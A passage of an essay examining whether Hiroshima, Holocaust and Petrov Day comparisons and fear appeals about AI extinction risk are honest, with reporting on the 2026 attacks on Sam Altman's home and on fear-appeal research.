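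The fans probably weren't thinking about Hiroshima. To them, the mushroom cloud meant a film, or just something enormous. People who put one on a slide about AI have a more serious purpose, but they often choose it for the same reason, to convey enormous scale quickly.

### What the survivors have said about AI

Hibakusha seem to have said very little in public about AI, and even less about AI as a cause of extinction. The City of Hiroshima's *Peace Declaration* (2026), which the mayor read on the August anniversary, doesn't mention AI. Officials and scientists close to their cause have mentioned it briefly. In August 2025 the governors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki endorsed NTI's *Statement by Cultural Leaders on 80th Commemoration of Atomic Bombings* (2025), which warns that AI and other new technologies "pose new unknown risks to already complex systems". *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025),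 from Pugwash, a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, asks researchers to address the "destabilizing risks" of AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. Both texts are about peace and nuclear weapons, and neither uses Hiroshima as an image of what AI might do.

*Hiroshima City films A-bomb testimony to develop AI system for simulated dialogue* (Shimotaka, 2024) describes how city officials filmed 93-year-old Sadao Yamamoto answering questions from thirteen schoolchildren. Visitors will ask a screen a question, and the AI system will choose the most suitable of his recorded answers. Yamamoto was pleased that survivors now had a way to leave their testimony behind. Using only recorded answers is an important safeguard, because a chatbot that invented answers could attribute opinions to him on any subject, including AI.

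This silence is neither permission nor refusal. But survivors and their cities have clearly opposed nuclear weapons, and some borrowings contradict them. In August 2026, Nagasaki's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, called nuclear deterrence "extremely dangerous and fragile" and nuclear weapons an "absolute evil", Yamaguchi reports. A strategist can argue for an AI version of deterrence, or for a new Manhattan Project, but can't fairly claim the dead of Nagasaki as support. Campaigners who present nuclear diplomacy as a success also have a problem, because Hiroshima complained in its declaration that the conference to review the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had just failed to agree on a final document for the third time running.

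It is safer to let survivors speak on their own subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about both nuclear weapons and AI, has published Toshiki Fujimori's testimony to the United Nations. In it, he remembers his family searching for a sister they never found, and he asks for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Readers may think of other dangers, but nobody has attributed views about those dangers to him.

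### A signing in the Peace Memorial Park

On July 9 and 10, 2024, more than 150 people from thirteen countries met in Hiroshima to discuss the ethics of AI. Representatives of eleven religions took part, and sixteen new signatories added their names to the Rome Call for AI Ethics in the Peace Memorial Park, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The Call, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others first signed in 2020, doesn't discuss extinction. Its six principles, in the text reproduced in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

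The organisers chose Hiroshima because, according to Rome Call's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), no other city "bears witness to the consequences of destructive technology" as it does. The mayor, Matsui (2024), welcomed the guests in a letter that recommended the riverside cafés and asked them to visit the Cenotaph, the monument to the victims. He did not mention the dangers of AI. On the second morning, the participants were due to hear a survivor speak, adopt a joint text, and lay flowers at the Cenotaph before the signing.

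The joint text, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal*, says its signatories learned from survivors' experiences what an advanced technology can do. It quotes the promise on the Cenotaph that "we shall not repeat the evil". The AI dangers it stresses most are weapons that attack without human judgment and a machine that decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It also calls for the total abolition of nuclear weapons, as Nihon Hidankyo does, so the visitors gave something back by adding their names to the survivors' own cause.

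Some of the borrowing was less careful. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Hiroshima "a compelling backdrop", which makes the city sound like scenery. The planned timetable (Religions for Peace Japan, *平和のためのAI倫理*, 2024) gave the survivor 20 minutes and IBM, Cisco and Microsoft 15 minutes each, and made the visit to the atomic bomb museum optional. A company that sells AI benefits a good deal from being photographed with priests and rabbis in a place of mourning.

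Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) reports that participants at the meeting also emphasized what AI could do for peace instead of its possible apocalyptic threat. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that "the people of Hiroshima turned the narrative around", and that the signatories hoped to do the same for AI. But the people of Hiroshima rebuilt their city without playing down the danger of the weapon that destroyed it, and they have spent decades demanding its abolition.

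A mayor can't give permission for every survivor, either. Kawano criticizes the same mayor for an agreement that made Hiroshima's park a "sister" of the Pearl Harbor memorial. A local group of survivors' descendants and their allies warned that such agreements obliterate the past. Even so, a visitor who hears a survivor and takes up the survivors' demand has done more to justify the comparison than a speaker who takes a photograph from the internet.

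### The Holocaust on your plate

The most carefully argued objection to borrowing from a catastrophe comes from a legal case about animals. In March 2004 the German branch of the animal rights group PETA planned seven posters that paired photographs of concentration camp prisoners with photographs of farm animals. One showed starving, naked prisoners beside starving cattle. Another, titled "The Holocaust on your plate", said that farmers and butchers in Europe kill as many animals every hour as the Nazis killed people in the whole Holocaust. Three leaders of Germany's Central Council of Jews, who had all survived the Holocaust as children, asked a Berlin court to stop the campaign, and it did.

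PETA took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found unanimously in *PETA Deutschland v. Germany* (2012) that Germany had not violated PETA's freedom of expression. The court began by accepting that the treatment of farm animals is a matter of public interest, so only weighty reasons could justify silencing the campaign, and that PETA had not set out to degrade the prisoners.

However, the German courts had found that PETA confronted survivors with their own suffering for the sake of another cause, which the judgment calls "instrumentalisation". The photographs made this worse by showing victims at their most helpless, and the campaign made their fate seem banal. The European judges also gave weight to Germany's special obligation towards Jews living there. The ban was mild, since it covered seven posters and punished nobody, and PETA hadn't shown that it lacked other ways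 to get attention.

Austria's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result over the same posters in 2006, and thought they might even do some good by reviving the memory of Nazi crimes. Two of the European judges, Boštjan Zupančič and Dean Spielmann, agreed with the ruling against PETA but disliked its reliance on German history, which seemed to imply that the posters could be acceptable in a country without that history, such as Iceland. They preferred Immanuel Kant's principle that one must treat every human being as an end, and they thought PETA had used the prisoners as an instrument. English (2012) complained in *Peta Deutschland v Germany* that, in certain contexts, merely referring to the camps now seemed as serious an offence as denying the Holocaust, but this overstates the ruling, which concerned seven particular posters.

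Most of these reasons can be carried over to warnings about AI, although with different force.

| Reason given against the posters | Does it apply to a warning about AI that uses Hiroshima? |
|---|---|
| They used survivors' suffering for another cause | Yes, unless survivors have agreed or the speaker is discussing the bomb itself |
| They showed victims at their most helpless | Yes, for photographs of the burned and dead; hardly at all for the city's name |
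| They put human victims on a level with animals | No, because both catastrophes happen to people |
| Germany has a special obligation to Jews living there | Partly: American speakers belong to the country that dropped the bomb |
| The campaigners had other means | Yes, since anyone can state the danger literally |

The third row removes much of the insult that the German courts saw in the posters. An AI warning can still belittle the dead by using them as a unit of measurement. The deaths of eight billion people, for example, would equal about 57,000 Hiroshimas. This comparison adds nothing to the statement that everyone would die, and it makes the 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima look small.

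The last row is the hardest for campaigners to answer. PETA argued that people see so much advertising that only a drastic image gets their attention. AI campaigners could say the same, but they have no experiment showing that invoking the bomb persuades people better than a plain statement.

Kant held that it is wrong to treat people *merely* as a means, so his principle allows using a survivor's story with her consent and for a purpose she shares. Without the word "merely", the principle would condemn the museum in Hiroshima, which displays a dead child's lunchbox to persuade visitors. A historian who explains how nuclear inspections began isn't exploiting anyone's suffering. But a speaker who shows a charred body, says "now imagine this, but with AI" and moves to the next slide is doing roughly what PETA did.

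Survivors make comparisons too. When Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Prize, Mimaki said that bleeding children in Gaza reminded him of Japan 80 years earlier. Israel's ambassador in Tokyo answered that such comparisons distort history and dishonour the victims. Mimaki was entitled to say what his own childhood resembled, but that did not settle whether the comparison was fair to everyone else.

### Petrov Day

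Many people who worry about AI also mark a Cold War anniversary of their own. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't trust the new system. He later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

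Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2007 that people mark the date of Petrov's decision. Jim Babcock later wrote a booklet for a ceremony in which guests light candles and take turns reading aloud. The readings cover the history of technology, from fire to the atomic bomb and Petrov's decision, and dangers still to come. Two gatherings can agree to a "hardcore mode", in which each has a button that ends the other's party.

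LessWrong turned the button into an online game. In 2019 its staff gave 125 users codes that could take down the site's front page for a day, and nobody used one. In 2020 they gave codes to 270 users. An account posing as an administrator messaged one of them that several people had to enter their codes quickly to keep the site running. He entered his, and the page went down.

This case is much easier to defend than a picture of Hiroshima. The false alarm killed no one, so there are no victims to offend, and Petrov accepted several awards for what he did before he died in 2017. His superiors had reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly. The day also honours a kind of achievement that people easily forget, because its result was that nothing happened. (It may exaggerate the achievement. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither side would have launched on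 the evidence of a single system.)

The game has a serious lesson as well, about numbers. If each person with a code has an independent chance *p* of using it, then

chance that nobody does = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the front page would survive 28% of the time with 125 code-holders and 7% of the time with 270. The same reasoning applies to any danger that a single careless group could cause, and many of the participants see AI as such a danger.

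The complaint that the game trivializes the event is also reasonable. Losing a front page for a day is a nuisance, and some players treated the game as a joke, which upset others. The more interesting criticism is that the game misrepresents Petrov's decision. He had to decide whether to believe an alarm, under pressure and with poor evidence, when his duty was to report what the system showed. The players in 2019 had no alarm to judge and only had to do nothing, as the organisers hoped they would.

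The fake message of 2020 happened to resemble the real event much more closely. A man received a false warning of a disaster, believed it, and had very little time to respond.

Petrov is also an awkward hero for people raising an alarm, because he is famous for deciding that a warning of catastrophe was false. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated could celebrate the same anniversary. But Petrov reached his decision by asking what a real attack would look like and how far he could trust the instrument, not by assuming the warning was false because earlier ones had been wrong or because the people who believed it seemed hysterical. In 2024 LessWrong built this kind of judgment into its game by giving two players Petrov's job. They watched unreliable reports of incoming missiles and had to tell the generals on their own side whether an attack had begun.

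## When is a frightening image of AI honest?

Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether an alarm was true. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has the same problem, and also has to work out whether the people raising the alarm believe it. Those people could be honest but wrong about the danger, or right about it but describe it in a misleading way.

### Fear that fits

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle offers a way to tell honest appeals to fear from manipulation. He defines manipulating people as trying to make their beliefs, emotions or attention fall short of a standard. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on a detail that hardly matters to the choice. On this account, a friend who screams at you about an oncoming car isn't manipulating you, because fear suits the situation.

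The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that Noggle judges manipulation by which responses the speaker thinks are fitting, while others, such as Jason Hanna, judge it by which responses really are fitting. Suppose a campaigner sincerely but wrongly believes that AI will probably kill everyone. On Noggle's view she is mistaken, but on Hanna's she may be manipulating her audience. Noggle's view is better for judging honesty, because honesty depends on whether people say what they think. By that standard, a frightening image is honest if the fear it is meant to cause matches the danger the speaker believes in.

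The match has to cover the kind of danger as well as its size.

| What the speaker believes | What the speaker tells people | Honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is nearly certain | "Everyone will die" | Yes |
| Extinction has a 10% chance | "Everyone will die" | No, this exaggerates |
| Extinction is nearly certain | "AI raises some challenges" | No, this understates |
| AI may kill people as a by-product | "The robots hate us" | No, this makes people afraid of the wrong thing |

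An editor who puts a Terminator above an article about badly specified goals fails in the last way, unless he really expects armed robots.

Most philosophers allow some manipulation in emergencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Exaggerating a little to save everyone from extinction is harder to justify, because the interrogator has already tried reasoning with the terrorist, who is causing the danger, whereas campaigners can still reason with the public, which has done nothing wrong. Exaggeration could also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

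### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states a condition and a result, without an image such as a golem or a bomb. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," they write, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

There is good reason to believe them, since Yudkowsky has said much the same for years. In one way the title is more honest than his best-known earlier statement, because the book is clearly meant seriously. The earlier statement was a 2022 post in which he wrote that survival was unattainable and announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the post appeared on April 1 and was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Readers could reasonably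 wonder how much of it he meant.

Most critics dispute the claim rather than the sincerity of the people making it. The reviewer in Reason calls the claim extraordinary and complains that the evidence is "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that no observation could disprove it. They also have an interest, since they run a start-up that aims to automate human work, and they say their own critics tell them this work will destroy the world. According to Kraus, the case depends on three unsettled questions.

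That last objection is the most damaging to the title. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares need to be right on all three questions and have an independent 80% chance of being right on each. The chance that they are right on all three is then 0.8³, or about 51%. This would still be a terrible risk, but the title would have to be *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Might Die*. They evidently think their chances are much better than that, so the title passes the honesty test. This only shows that the title is good evidence of what they believe. Whether their confidence is justified depends on their arguments.

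### Warnings from people who sell AI

The test is harder to apply to a company that warns of extinction while selling AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Building AI doesn't prove they were insincere, any more than it did for Elon Musk, but what a company does is evidence of what its leaders believe. Wright (2026) points out in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation. The fund backed a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years. Brockman and Sam Altman may disagree, but a legislator who hears OpenAI's warnings should ask which of those warnings the company acts on.

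Some critics, such as Timnit Gebru's institute, say that alarm about AI works as advertising for AI companies. Alarm may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford. If a compulsory safety test cost $5 million, it would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with $5 million.

Both effects are plausible, but a case from April 2026 shows that the interests can be more complicated. Anthropic said that its new model Mythos could find and exploit flaws in all the major operating systems, and it held the model back from general release while firms such as Apple and Microsoft repaired their software. The warning was good publicity, but holding the model back delayed sales. The investor Brad Gerstner then used the danger to argue against regulation, praising Anthropic on a podcast for managing without government guidance. According to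 Wright, Gerstner's firm owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI worth billions of dollars.

The charge also doesn't fit everyone who raises the alarm. MIRI, for example, sells no AI and wants to prohibit the companies' most ambitious projects. People who dismiss the danger may also have money at stake. A sensible way to test the sincerity of either side is to compare what they say in public with what they tell investors and what they lobby for, since a sincere belief should be much the same in all three.

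A related complaint is that the extinction story comes from a small circle of people who fund and quote one another. This is partly true of the campaign groups. According to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, PauseAI, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, took its name from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, now its largest single funder. The founders of Stop AI, a more confrontational group, came from PauseAI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI argues that its concern is "not a fringe position" and is the consensus among the foremost experts. Many prominent researchers signed the 2023 statement, so the concern is not fringe, but there is no consensus, because experts as eminent as Yann LeCun consider the risk negligible.

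The campaigners also can't assume that the public shares their particular fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but generally because of jobs and human relationships. A small group can still be right, but its size is a reason for outsiders to check its arguments.

### Do frightening messages work?

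Honest fear may still fail to persuade anyone. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Most of the messages were about dangers such as smoking, cancer and bad driving. The researchers measured the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour as

*d* = (average with the frightening message − average in the comparison group) ÷ spread of answers

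The average *d* was 0.29, so a typical person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%. One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, called the effect "still small" and advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress (2015).

Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. In one study in the collection, by Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella, a frightening message had no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). Not every study found this pattern, but it held on average. Some theorists had predicted that fear without an efficacy statement would backfire, and others that very frightening messages would make people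 stop listening. Tannenbaum and colleagues found support for neither prediction.

This is mildly encouraging for people who want to warn about AI, but the comparison is loose because nobody can avoid a superintelligence by changing their habits, the way a smoker can quit. The closest study in the collection may be one from 1965 in which listeners heard about a threat to themselves, their families or the nation. The threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), though that sample had only 24 people.

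The most useful addition to a warning about AI is therefore probably a specific action the listener can take, such as asking a legislator to vote for a particular bill. Fear appeals worked better for things people do once, like getting a vaccination, than for things they have to keep doing, like exercise. But a campaign for an AI treaty would need the same people to keep acting for years.

Critics also say that repeated alarms lose their effect. The 2015 analysis has little evidence on this. One small study in it, from 1977, compared a single exposure to a frightening message with several, and the message did worse than its comparison in both cases (−0.99 and −1.23). With about 40 people in each sample, the difference between those figures means very little. People will probably stop listening to someone who keeps announcing dates that pass without incident. But a speaker who thinks the danger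 grows every year can't honestly stop mentioning it just because the audience is bored, though she can report what has changed since last time.

### Threats and attacks

The most serious objection is that apocalyptic talk may lead somebody to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI alerted security staff at the big AI companies, according to the statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. It also told Kirchner in a message that, as far as it knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". He was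 still missing in April 2026.

On April 10, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it at 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a gate. About 90 minutes later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found him carrying kerosene and a document with a section titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The document also listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and stated that if he was going to call on others to kill, he had to lead by example.

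Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, his lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

*Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman?* (Muir, 2026) reports that two days after the firebombing, a man and a woman fired shots at Altman's house from a car. Earlier that month, somebody had shot into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, who found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Opposition to data centres is often about noise and electricity bills, so neither shooting is good evidence about whether talk of extinction leads to violence.

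Moreno-Gama's own words are better evidence. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on a server linked to PauseAI, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, and wrote of "a race to the grave" and of being "close to midnight". So he had absorbed several of the images that campaigners use. However, KRDO reports that he also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. That killing had nothing to do with AI. Someone in a psychotic state might have taken up another cause if he had never heard of this one.

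The groups he had contacted say they did not encourage him. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages on its public server in two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about one that was ambiguous. He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

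Others blamed the campaigners anyway. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he misquoted as "If we build it everyone dies". The mistake matters, because the real title says *anyone*. If every builder is equally dangerous, killing the head of one company would leave all the others at work. Somebody who accepts the title has a reason to want a treaty that binds all of them, and no reason to attack Altman. (Yudkowsky's willingness to see governments bomb an illegal data centre makes this harder to explain to an angry reader, though enforcing a treaty is very different from a private attack.)

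But people don't always act on the logical conclusion. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". She could be right even if the effect is tiny. If a warning reaches ten million people and drives one in ten million to violence, the expected result is one attack. No experiment could detect an effect that small, so neither side can prove its case with the evidence available.

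Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, put more weight on whether people feel heard. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after others ignored their complaints. Wright similarly suspects that the power of rich opponents of regulation did as much to provoke the attacker as Yudkowsky's arguments did. Wright admits he is guessing about one man's mind, and the opposite view is also a guess.

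Campaigners can do something about the risk without settling who is right. In the *Washington Post* report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, said that he didn't blame the AI safety community, but that preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said that nonviolent organizing gives people something other than violence to do. Research on fear appeals offers a little support for this, since frightened people are more likely to do what a message recommends if they think doing it will help. The choice of image may matter too, although nobody seems to have tested this. Unlike the overflowing cauldron, the demon and the Antichrist give a frightened listener somebody to hate, because a demon needs a summoner and the Antichrist has legionnaires.

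### When calm words mislead

After the attack, Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". That is good advice if he meant that they should stop treating opponents as monsters, but if he meant that people who expect a catastrophe should make it sound less likely, he was asking them to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists understating the drawbacks of a choice as a manipulative tactic. It also quotes the philosopher Marcia Baron, who regards manipulativeness as one extreme and the refusal to try to stop a drunk guest from driving home as the other.

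Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone, and tells a parliamentary committee that AI "raises important questions". His statement is true, but he knows the committee will conclude from it that he isn't very worried.

People who speak this way usually say that they want to keep the trust of officials and academics. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observes that moderates and MIRI each believe what they say, and that each group also thinks its own tone is better publicity. MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious language and would respond to a clear warning. The two groups are unlikely to both be right about publicity, but both could be honest. A moderate can honestly campaign on job losses if he thinks they matter, but he misleads people if he is asked directly about extinction and gives a lower figure than he believes.

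### Plainer alternatives

A speaker can avoid most of these problems by stating the danger literally and attaching a probability. Evan Hubinger did this when he estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade. The 2023 statement on extinction is also literal, but it gives no figure, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it.

Numbers can also frighten or reassure. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die. A careful speaker would therefore give both figures. She would also state the period and her assumptions about what people will do, and admit that the number is a judgment: "If companies carry on as they are, I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and a 90% chance that it doesn't. Nobody has measured this." This is less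 memorable than calling AI a demon, but it lets a listener who disagrees see which claim or assumption to dispute.

Better Images of AI, the project that objects to Terminators and glowing brains, runs a free online library of alternatives that anyone can publish if they credit the artist. Many show the people and materials behind AI, such as workers labelling data, the minerals in chips and rows of servers. These pictures suit an article about how companies build AI, and they show the makers, whom Terminators and glowing brains leave out. They are less useful for an article about extinction, because a photograph of a data centre looks the same whether or not the system inside is harmless. An honest editor could still use the photograph and explain the danger in the caption.
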